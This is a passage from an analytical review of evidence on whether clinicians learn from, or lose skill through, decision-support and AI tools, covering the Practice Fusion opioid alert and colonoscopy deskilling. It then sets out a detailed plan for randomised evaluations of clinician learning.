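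But the crossover was a weak test of learning. The computer used 390 rules, and in two months a resident may have met many of them only once or twice, so the study could easily have missed a small lasting effect. Residents may also have forgotten most of the rules but learned a few that were new to them, which the overall result would not show. A short quiz before the first reminder would have identified the rules residents didn't already know, which were the only ones that could show learning.

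### Three habits in Chicago

Petito and colleagues (2025) ran a withdrawal study with a much stronger design, following 371 clinicians at 60 primary-care practices in Chicago. According to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned practices to have decision support or not for 18 months, then switched it off and followed them for another year. The software aimed to reduce unnecessary prostate cancer screening with prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood tests, unnecessary urine testing, and overtreatment of diabetes in older patients.

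Clinicians who had used the software ordered fewer urine tests than the comparison group, and neither group's rate changed much over the following year, so this improvement appears to have lasted. PSA testing rose during the year among clinicians who had lost the software, but not in the comparison group. Diabetes overtreatment was slightly less common among former users at the start of the year, but by the end the groups were indistinguishable.

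The same clinicians lost the same software at the same time, so general differences in memory or motivation can't easily explain why one effect lasted and two didn't. Differences between the decisions themselves are a more likely reason. PSA testing may have risen again because patients ask for it. A man who expects the test every year will bring it up again, and his doctor has to argue against it each time without a prompt. Presumably, few patients ask for a urine test when they feel well.

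PSA testing could also rise after the trial because doctors postponed some men's tests until the next year, even if those doctors still remember the advice. That backlog should clear within a year or two, whereas forgotten advice would keep the rate high. For diabetes, the gap could have closed because former users got worse or because other clinicians improved, and HealthDay doesn't report which.

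Petito and colleagues concluded that hospitals should generally leave this kind of decision support in place, or show it less often to reduce alert fatigue. That seems sensible advice for patient care. But the researchers counted tests and treatments, so doctors who went back to PSA testing may still remember the case against it.

### The Practice Fusion alert

The largest withdrawal study concerns an alert that gave deliberately wrong advice. In March 2016, Practice Fusion, which supplied electronic health records to US medical practices, signed contracts with Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. Purdue agreed to pay about $1 million for an alert that would increase prescriptions of its extended-release opioids. The alert looked to doctors like neutral medical information. It went live that July and appeared more than 230 million times before Practice Fusion suspended it in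 spring 2019.

Practice Fusion's software first prompted the doctor to record a pain score and complete a questionnaire about the pain. If the patient reported a score of four or more twice within four months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the software then showed the doctor a menu of treatments. Practice Fusion had put opioid therapy on the menu whatever the patient's condition, including for pain that was less than severe. The other options came from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The article was not meant as a guide to treatment, but a doctor who checked only that it existed would have been reassured.

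*The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) used a sample of 57,138 physicians to compare 5,401 who had adopted Practice Fusion's software with others in the same specialties and areas who used different record systems. All of the adopters had done so before 2016, so they can't have chosen the software for the alert. The researchers counted Medicare prescription claims for long-acting opioids, the slow-release type that Purdue sold. Medicare is the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people.

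| Long-acting opioid claims per physician per year | 2013–15, before the alert | 2016–18, alert running | 2019–21, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Comparison physicians | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as regulators tightened the rules and the dangers of opioids became better known. It fell by 50% in the comparison group but only 41% among Practice Fusion users, who went from prescribing less than their neighbours to prescribing more. After adjusting for patients' characteristics and local trends, Li and Zhou estimate that Practice Fusion users filed 5.9% more claims during the alert years than the comparison group's trend would predict, and 11.6% more after the alert ended.

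The formula above gives a retained share close to 200%, but removing the alert did not strengthen its effect. The effect grew each year while the alert was running and levelled off after 2019. The 5.9% is an average that includes the early years, when physicians had seen few alerts, while the 11.6% describes physicians who had already had nearly three years of them. It would be fairer to use the alert's last full year as the starting point. The later period also includes the first months of 2019, when the alert was still on.

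The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the alert. This isn't certain, because the comparison physicians prescribed more to begin with. If pressure from regulators fell hardest on the heaviest prescribers, their claims would have dropped faster anyway. Li and Zhou offer some reassurance that the trends were parallel. They didn't differ clearly before 2016, and short-acting opioids, which the alert didn't promote, showed no significant change while it was running. The overall effect also stays statistically significant if the trends drifted apart after 2016, as long as the year-to-year drift was no more than three-quarters of the largest one before the alert.

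Patients could also explain the persistence. A doctor who starts a patient on a long-acting opioid may find it very hard to stop prescribing it, and the patient may keep coming back for it. Claims would then stay high even if the doctor had learned nothing. Li and Zhou checked for this in several ways.

The researchers first looked at how many patients received the drugs. Practice Fusion users prescribed them to 2.8% more patients during the alert years and 4.3% more afterwards, with no significant change in the supply per patient. The researchers take this as a sign that doctors were prescribing the drugs to new patients, but it isn't conclusive, because patients who started during the alert years and were still taking the drug in 2020 would also raise the later count.

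Physicians who moved provide a better test, since they left most of their patients behind. Among those who moved to another city after 2019, former Practice Fusion users filed 13.9% more claims, although this was significant only at the 10% level. The increases in cost and days of supply were clearer. Among physicians who changed their main employer or hospital, former users filed 15.3% more claims, a highly significant difference, but some of these physicians may have kept their patients. The pattern also held for physicians who moved to another state, who usually can't keep prescribing for patients in the old one.

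Private insurance records add some support. First-time users' spending on Purdue's products rose in areas with more Practice Fusion users relative to other areas, both during and after the alert. These records can't be linked to individual doctors, so they show only that the areas differed. Together, the checks make it unlikely that returning patients explain the whole effect.

It is much less clear whether the doctors' beliefs changed or only their habits. A doctor who came to believe that long-acting opioids suit moderate pain would file the same claims as one who knew they don't, and would say so in an interview, but prescribed them out of habit. Li and Zhou refer to both habits and distorted beliefs, but insurance data don't show which changed. Their statistical model attributes 54% of the effect in the alert years to lasting change in the physicians rather than the direct influence of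 the prompt. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and "lasting change" covers both habit and belief.

A few details suggest that the lasting effect came from belief rather than habit. It was smaller in states where the public paid more attention to Practice Fusion's legal settlement in 2020, which would be expected if the news corrected a false belief. State laws that restricted opioid prescribing made no meaningful difference. Physicians with more experience of these drugs were less affected, perhaps because they had firmer views. But news of a scandal can also make a doctor question a habit. Asking the physicians which patients should get long-acting opioids would have tested their beliefs far more directly, and it would still be worth doing with those who have never heard of the case.

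Whichever it was, the result suggests that doctors don't simply forget what a tool tells them. In the best-documented case of a tool having a lasting influence on experienced physicians, a drug company had paid for the tool's lesson, which was false.

### Colonoscopy without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists watch live video of the bowel and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. According to Sánchez, the study included 19 endoscopists and 1,443 procedures.

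The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. A 6-point fall would mean that doctors working without AI miss every adenoma in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

Patients' age and sex don't seem to explain the fall, although both are strongly related to detection. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. After the researchers adjusted for such factors, the odds of detection were 31% lower following exposure to AI, a slightly larger drop than the 27% implied by the raw rates.

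The study used existing records and had no comparison group of endoscopists who never got AI, so other changes at the centres could be mistaken for deskilling. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A heavier workload, for example, would give doctors less time to look.

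The confidence interval may also be too narrow. It is about as wide as it would be if all 1,443 procedures were independent, but only 19 doctors carried them out. If a few of them performed worse for a few months or changed how they worked, the average could shift noticeably.

The endoscopists also continued to use the AI for other patients, so the study measured their unaided performance between periods of assisted work. They may have lost some visual skill, or they may have paid less attention because they were used to having software check the images too. If attention was the problem, it might recover within days of removing the AI entirely. Nobody tested this, and Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs confirming rather than an established effect.

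The study drew several published replies. Levartovsky and Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, cite Lyell and Coiera's work on how hard automated suggestions are to check. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, however, followed the long-term use of similar software in a prospective observational study. In February 2026, they reported that detection had not declined and that there was no evidence of deskilling. They added that only large, long-term studies could determine whether AI-supported colonoscopy affects patients' outcomes.

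AI might even help beginners build the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to those who had trained without it, once they were working independently. Those who had trained with AI had better quality measures. The study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily produce such a result. Still, experienced doctors and trainees may respond to AI in opposite ways.

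*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective Norwegian trial from 2026, was designed to look for both effects at different levels of experience. It used a measure from Norway's national quality registry, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate. According to the trial report, evidence on whether AI improves or erodes endoscopists' skills over time is still scarce.

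Even if the Polish estimate is right, hospitals may still have good reason to use the software. Suppose AI raises detection by nine points when it is on, as in one of the trials that Sánchez reviews, and detection falls six points below its original level when the AI is off. Patients as a group still benefit as long as doctors have the AI for more than 40% of examinations. Recent studies of everyday use have cast doubt on whether the gains in trials carry over to ordinary practice. If the gain there is only two points, doctors need the AI for more than 75% of examinations.

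This evidence concerns a visual skill, so a fall in polyp detection is weak evidence of what an endoscopist knows about the research. For question-answering tools, the closest parallel is probably the skill of reading a study and judging whether it applies to a patient, which also takes practice. No withdrawal study appears to have tested that skill.

### Why some effects may outlast the tool

Repetition may explain the difference between the Practice Fusion and Indianapolis results, but it can't explain the results in Chicago. Practice Fusion's alert delivered a single message for nearly three years, and its effect grew as doctors saw more of it, while the Indianapolis residents had two months with hundreds of rules. In Chicago, clinicians had 18 months of advice on each topic, yet only the effect on urine testing clearly lasted.

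What the tool supplied may matter more. If it drew clinicians' attention to something, the benefit should disappear almost as soon as the tool is removed, because they have to notice that thing again with every patient. If it taught them facts, their performance should decline gradually as they forget, and more slowly for facts they use often. If it built a habit, the habit should last until something disrupts it. Psychologists often find that habits depend on familiar surroundings, so a habit should weaken when a doctor moves to a new clinic. The physicians in the opioid study who moved kept prescribing at a higher rate, which is weak evidence that their beliefs had changed, or at least that their habit was tied to the kind of patient rather than the place.

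The speed of the decline is therefore worth recording. Two studies could both report that a gain had gone after a year, even though it disappeared in the first week in one and lasted nine months in the other. The hospital in the first study would need a permanent reminder, while the hospital in the second might manage with a refresher twice a year.

What clinicians do after a tool is removed also depends on the conditions they work in. Doctors in Leeds lost their gains when they stopped hearing how accurate they were, and clinicians in Chicago went back to a test that patients probably ask for. Lasting knowledge is of limited use if everything else in the clinic favors the old practice. A bad habit may also last because nobody complains. For example, a patient who gets an opioid for moderate pain may well leave satisfied.

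Showing advice less often, as Petito and colleagues suggest, would also make these effects easier to study. A hospital could show a reminder at a random one in five suitable visits, without the clinician knowing beforehand which ones. If she orders the right test nearly as often without the reminder as with it, she probably no longer needs it every time. If she orders the test only when the reminder appears, the hospital can turn the reminder back on for every patient the same day.

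## Planning a complete evaluation, with a worked example

A hospital can randomise which research findings the tool may show a clinician, as well as when reminders appear, to find out whether she learned those findings from the tool. To build a full evaluation around this, researchers list the findings clinicians might learn, decide what to randomise and what to compare, log what the tool displays and what clinicians check, and test clinicians without the tool, both immediately and after a delay. Before starting, they write down what result will count as learning.

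Ordinary evaluations of decision support don't measure learning. The NIH Collaboratory, a US programme that supports trials in everyday care, describes final evaluations in terms of process measures and clinical outcomes. The nearest model for an evaluation that includes learning is ICEKUBE, an Italian trial. *Clinical evidence continuous medical education* (Moja, Moschetti and colleagues, 2008) sets out the plan, and *A continuing medical education program based in high quality evidence* (Moja, 2014) gives the results. Doctors worked through online cases using a compendium of treatment research and earned education credits. Because they had set out to learn, the trial can't show whether learning happens as a by-product of using decision support, but most of its design would suit a study of that question.

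### Listing the findings

The best findings to use are new enough that most clinicians don't know them and relevant often enough to come up within a few weeks. Douthit and colleagues advise basing decision-support content on a reputable source, such as research evidence or an accredited agency's guideline, and not on expert opinion alone. For each finding, the researchers write a one-sentence statement, a test question and a note of which patients it applies to.

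Evaluators also have to check that the tool can show clinicians the research in question. According to Moja, the reference service DynaMed cited important new systematic reviews in 2009–10 at about five times the rate of the next two services, EBM Guidelines and UpToDate.

The findings should be unrelated, because otherwise learning one will improve answers about another. Moja and colleagues give the example of teaching about heart disease that stresses diabetes control. Doctors who received it might also do better on diabetes questions, even if diabetes was meant to be the comparison topic.

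Holding back a finding is acceptable only if the delay is unlikely to harm anyone. For example, researchers could hold back a finding that one of two otherwise equally good skin creams works a few days faster, but not a warning that a common drug damages the liver. A panel outside the research team should approve the list and be able to release a finding early. After the last test, the tool should show every finding to everyone. If a clinician asks the tool directly about a held-back finding, it should probably answer, and the researchers can allow for that in the analysis.

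Pletcher, Flaherman and colleagues recommend in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Electronic Health Record Interventions* (2020) that an ethics board review every such trial. They think patients may not need to give individual consent when the risk is minimal and the software supports clinicians' decisions without controlling them. But in a study of learning, the clinicians are research subjects who take tests, so they should consent. The researchers can tell them that the tool will withhold some findings for a few months, but needn't say which ones. Employers shouldn't see individual scores.

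### Choosing what to randomise

*Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision support inside record systems. Researchers randomised clusters, such as whole clinics, in 52% of the trials, clinicians in 25%, patients in 23%, and research findings in none.

Randomising patients, as the Dana-Farber trial did, works badly for measuring learning. *Computer-Based Driving in Dementia Decision Tool With Mail Support* reports a trial that randomised physicians instead, because a physician might learn the tool's approach with one patient and apply it to a patient in the control group. This effect, called contamination, was a nuisance in that trial, but it is the learning that this evaluation aims to measure.

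| What researchers randomise | Main advantage | Main problem when measuring learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Can reveal a general gain or loss of skill | Colleagues talk, and people differ widely in what they already know |
| Clinics | Keeps close colleagues in the same group | There may be few clinics, and they may differ a lot |
| Periods with the tool on or off | Every clinician works both ways | What she learns in an "on" period stays with her in the next "off" period |
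| Findings | Each clinician serves as her own comparison | A general gain or loss of skill affects both sets of findings equally |

Randomising clinics can also be hard. Pletcher and colleagues describe testing a set of standard orders for patients with chronic lung disease in a trial at their own institution. The investigators considered randomising admitting teams, but the record system didn't fully record who was on which team, and there were only a few teams, which were very different from each other. They randomised hospital stays instead.

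Randomising content is less familiar, but it has worked elsewhere without requiring readers to join groups. In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) tested whether the encyclopedia influences scientists. According to MIT CSAIL, Thompson's research laboratory, they wrote articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover, then posted a random half and withheld the rest.

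ICEKUBE did something similar with doctors. One group got six topics, the other got six different ones, and both took tests on all 12. Everyone received the same amount of teaching and attention. This matters because people can do better just from being in a study (the Hawthorne effect) or lose heart from being in the control group.

Software can also draw a separate random set of findings for each clinician, so that about half of the clinicians are eligible to see any given finding. Pletcher and colleagues recommend a true random-number generator over shortcuts such as the day of the week, since different kinds of patients may arrive at weekends.

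A study that randomises only findings can't detect deskilling. If clinicians get worse at judging research in general, their scores will fall on both sets of findings and the difference between the sets won't change. Detecting deskilling requires another group of clinicians who don't have the tool. *Action to Support Practices Implement Research Evidence (ASPIRE)*, a protocol for two trials in general practice, includes a similar group. In one trial, some practices get help with diabetes care and others with risky prescribing, and each serves as the other's comparison. Another group of practices gets no help, which lets the researchers check for the Hawthorne effect.

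### Recording what appears and testing what remains

For each clinician and finding, the software should log how often the finding appeared, which version of the text the clinician saw and whether she opened the source. It should also log when a withheld finding would have appeared, as AI Consult did in shadow mode.

Clicks alone won't show whether clinicians have learned. *Systematic review of patient safety interventions in dentistry* describes a trial in which either a flashing alert or the patients themselves prompted dentists to look up guidelines on patients' medical conditions. Look-ups rose in the first six months but had returned to their starting level by 18 months. The reviewers suggest that the dentists may have memorised the guidelines, but nobody tested this, and look-ups would also have fallen if the dentists had lost interest.

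Hospitals can already run the technical side of such a study. Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, repeatedly randomised the wording and pictures in alerts about quitting smoking. They compared the versions by how often clinicians accepted the alerts and found no significant differences. A short quiz for the same clinicians could have tested whether one version taught them more.

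The main test should present a new patient and make it hard to look up the answer, for example through supervision or a time limit. Some questions should describe patients to whom the finding doesn't apply. To measure awareness, researchers can add a recognition test that includes invented trials. If they also want to measure how clinicians perform with the tool, the cases answered with it should come last, because clinicians could learn the answers to the unaided test from its advice.

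Clinicians can also learn from the tests themselves. ICEKUBE reduced this problem by never giving a doctor the same case twice and by adding cases on other topics so that doctors couldn't guess which cases mattered. When findings are randomised, researchers can skip the first test, because clinicians' answers about the held-back findings show what they would have known anyway.

For the delayed test, they can test half of the findings in each set immediately and the other half some months later. The tool has to stop showing the findings in between, or the later score will partly reflect new exposure.

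ICEKUBE shows why the delay matters. After three months, scores on one set of topics had risen by 5.8 points among doctors who received the teaching and fallen by 6.0 points among those who hadn't. On the other set, scores had risen by 6.9 points with the teaching and 2.0 points without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After nine months, the two groups didn't differ significantly on either set.

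The trial could have missed a small lasting benefit, because only 104 of the 193 doctors completed it. The team had planned for 20% to drop out, but 46% did. When each clinician is her own comparison, a dropout removes answers from both conditions, so the two sets remain comparable. But the result then describes only the clinicians who stayed, who may be keener than the rest.

### A worked example

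All the numbers in this example are invented. A group of clinics uses a tool that displays a short summary of new research when it is relevant to the patient. The researchers choose 20 recent, non-urgent findings. For each clinician, the software randomly selects ten findings that it may show and withholds the other ten. After eight weeks, the clinicians answer one question on each finding without using the tool. They answer 46% of the questions correctly for findings the tool could show them and 40% for findings it withheld.

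**Effect of making a finding eligible = 46% − 40% = 6 points**

This comparison includes every eligible finding, even those that never appeared. A summary about gout can't appear if no patient with gout comes in. Suppose the tool displayed only 30% of the eligible findings. For every 100 eligible findings, clinicians gave six more correct answers than they would have otherwise, and all six must have come from the 30 findings they saw.

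**Effect of actual display = 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20 points**

Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. This estimate assumes that making a finding eligible changes a clinician's answer only by displaying the finding to her. If she heard about a finding from a colleague whose list also included it, some of the six extra answers may come from the 70 findings the tool never showed her, in which case 20 points would be too high.

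The calculation also assumes that the tool never showed her the held-back findings. If it displayed 5% of them because she asked about them, the researchers would instead divide by the difference in display rates, 0.25, and get 24 points. Either figure applies only to findings that came up in practice, and clinicians might learn more or less from findings about rarer problems.

Contamination reduces the measured effect only modestly in this design. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covered 234 articles on trials in mental health. Only 23 of the trials measured what share of the control group had received the treatment, and the median share was 13%. Suppose colleagues tell a clinician about 13% of all 20 findings, and she learns as much from hearing about a finding as from seeing it on the screen. Her score on the held-back findings rises by 2.6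 points, but her score on the eligible findings rises by only 1.8, because she has already seen some of the findings her colleagues mention. The measured effect therefore falls from 6 points to 5.2.

The researchers could instead give everyone at a clinic the same ten findings, so that colleagues have fewer held-back findings to pass on. *Contamination in trials of educational interventions* (2007), a British review, concludes that randomising clusters may reduce contamination unless whole clusters are affected. But clinicians would then learn some eligible findings from each other, so dividing by 0.30 would overstate the effect of seeing a finding on the screen. Asking clinicians after the test where they first heard of each finding would show how much this matters.

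### How many clinicians the study needs

The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of responses per condition:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

*p₁* and *p₂* are the expected scores, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. For scores of 46% and 40%, the result is 7.84 × 0.4884 ÷ 0.0036, or about 1,064 responses per condition. Each clinician answers ten questions in each condition, so the study needs about 107 clinicians.

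The formula treats every answer as independent, although answers from one clinician tend to resemble each other. If the researchers had randomised clinicians, with 20 questions each and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, they would have needed 1 + (19 × 0.1) = 2.9 times as many responses, or about 310 clinicians in all. When each clinician answers in both conditions, stable differences between people largely cancel out. The study may still need more than 107 clinicians if the tool teaches some people much more than others, or if a few findings account for most of the effect. A pilot would help the researchers check for both.

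To finish with 107 clinicians, the study would have to enroll 134 if 20% dropped out, or 199 if the dropout rate matched ICEKUBE's.

The display rate matters even more. If the tool displayed 15% of eligible findings instead of 30%, the same 20-point effect would produce only a 3-point difference between the two sets, and the study would need about 423 clinicians. Pletcher and colleagues describe the same kind of dilution in trials that randomise all patients and only afterwards identify those the advice applies to.

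Researchers can solve much of this problem by logging when held-back findings would have appeared. They can then compare only the findings that appeared or would have appeared, about three per clinician in each condition. If clinicians would know 40% of these findings without the tool and displaying them raises that to 60%, about 94 responses per condition are enough, and 32 clinicians could provide them. Logging works well for reminders and background comments but is harder with question-answering tools, because what a clinician asks may depend on what the tool has already shown her.

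### Why opened sources mislead

A clinician chooses which sources to open, probably because of what she already knows, so comparing findings whose source she opened with findings whose source she didn't would not reliably measure what she learned from opening them.

Suppose the tool displays 100 findings and the clinician already knows 40 of them. She opens the source for five of those 40 and for 30 of the 60 that are new to her. She learns 15 of those 30 new findings from reading the sources, and nothing from the summaries alone. On a later test, she gets 20 of the 35 opened findings right (57%) and 35 of the 65 unopened ones (54%). Without opening any sources, she would have known only five of the 35 opened findings (14%), so opening them raised her score on those findings by 43 percentage points. Comparing opened with unopened findings would put the gain at only three points.

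The error can also be in the opposite direction, for example when researchers compare residents' examination scores with their use of reference tools. To measure what opening a source adds, researchers could randomise how prominent the link is, as the Vanderbilt trial did.

### Adding wrong suggestions

To test whether clinicians learn false findings as easily as true ones, researchers need to show them deliberately wrong suggestions, which should appear only in simulated cases. *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* describes a useful way to prepare simulated cases. Its researchers adapted 15 cases from real referrals to a breast clinic at Guy's Hospital and had an expert panel review them. Then 24 clinicians worked through sets of five cases, with the software's advice turned on or off.

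A study of false learning needs a true and a false version of each claim. In the potassium example, the false version would leave out the condition about weak kidneys. A random third of the clinicians see the true version in a simulated case, a third see the false version, and a third see neither. Later, all of them judge both versions without the tool.

Some evidence suggests that a misleading version can influence experts. Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) gave each of 300 clinicians an abstract from a cancer trial with a non-significant main result. Half, chosen at random, read the published abstract, whose conclusion made the treatment sound better than the results justified. The other half read a version rewritten to remove this spin. Those who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), even though they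 also rated the trial as less rigorous. Because they were judging an abstract, this doesn't show what they would have remembered.

The comparison with clinicians who saw neither version is essential, because without it clinicians can seem better at rejecting errors than they are. Suppose 60% of those who saw the true version later accept it, and 35% of those who saw the false version accept that one. If 40% of the clinicians who saw neither version accept the true claim and 15% accept the false one, the tool raised acceptance by 20 points in both cases, so the clinicians absorbed the false claim as readily as the true one.

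A delayed test creates an ethical problem, because clinicians could act on a false belief when treating patients before the test. The researchers can instead test them at the end of the same session, after an unrelated task, and correct every false claim before they leave. For a longer delay, the researchers could make the false claims about an invented drug, which no patient takes. But clinicians have no prior knowledge of an invented drug to help them spot the error, so this version would probably exaggerate how easily they are fooled about familiar drugs.

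### Deciding what counts as learning

The researchers should register their main outcome before anyone uses the tool. In the worked example, they might conclude that clinicians learned if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in unaided scores at eight weeks is entirely above zero. Lasting learning would require the same result at the delayed test. If each test covers five findings from each set, they need about 213 clinicians to have the same power at both times.

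They should also decide what would count as evidence against learning. With 107 clinicians and two equal scores, the interval would run from about −4 to +4 points. Dividing by 0.30 gives an upper limit of 14 points for the effect of display, so a non-significant result from a study of this size wouldn't show that clinicians learn nothing from the tool.

The smallest effect worth having depends on the purpose. ICEKUBE set it at a 20-point improvement for a course, but a much smaller gain might be worthwhile from a tool that clinicians use anyway.

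In the table below, "higher" and "unchanged" compare eligible findings with held-back ones, or false claims that clinicians saw with ones they didn't. The last row uses the group without the tool.

| Assisted score | Unaided score | Acceptance of false claims | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Unchanged | Clinicians learn from the tool and reject most of its errors |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | Clinicians learn what the tool shows, whether true or false |
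| Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged | The tool helps only while it is on |
| Higher | Unchanged | Higher | Clinicians pick up errors without gaining correct knowledge |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Clinicians ignore the tool or already know the findings |
| Higher | Lower than in the group without the tool | Any | Tool users have lost skill or missed what others picked up |

The second row is the easiest to misread, because without wrong suggestions in the study, researchers would report it as a complete success. The fourth could occur if clinicians already knew most of the true findings, leaving their scores little room to rise. The researchers need unaided scores from before the tool arrived to separate the two explanations in the last row. Tests at several times after the tool is removed would show whether the loss is temporary.

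### Reporting the study

The standard checklist for randomised trials is CONSORT, which has 25 items and a flow diagram of participants. Moult and Yeates (2019) note in *Perils, pitfalls and potential for the use of reporting guidelines* that experiments in medical education rarely follow such checklists. *A systematic review of how studies describe educational interventions for evidence-based practice* found that only two of 61 studies cited a checklist.

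For trials inside record systems, Pletcher and colleagues would add the computer code, or an equivalent technical description, and screenshots or video of what clinicians saw. *Assessment of Programs Aimed to Decrease or Prevent Mistreatment of Medical Trainees* uses a list of six elements from education research by David Cook and others, including a conceptual framework, a clear statement of intent and a description of what the comparison group received.

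Trials of decision support often omit details needed to judge whether clinicians learned from it. Chen and colleagues found that only six of 106 trials mentioned whether the site had other decision support, although clinicians could learn the same finding from another alert. A site may have many alerts. At one institution, the number grew from 13 to 117 in five years, according to *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*. In 42 of the trials, staff also received education, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from the tool itself. Only 23 trials included a table describing the clinicians who used the tool.

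A report on learning should therefore state what else clinicians were taught during the study, and which version of the software they used. It should include the list of findings, the test questions, the display rate in each condition, the delay before each test and any contamination the researchers measured. It should also give the result for each finding separately. An average gain of six points could come from a small improvement on all ten findings or a large one on two, and a developer would need to know which before changing how the tool presents research.
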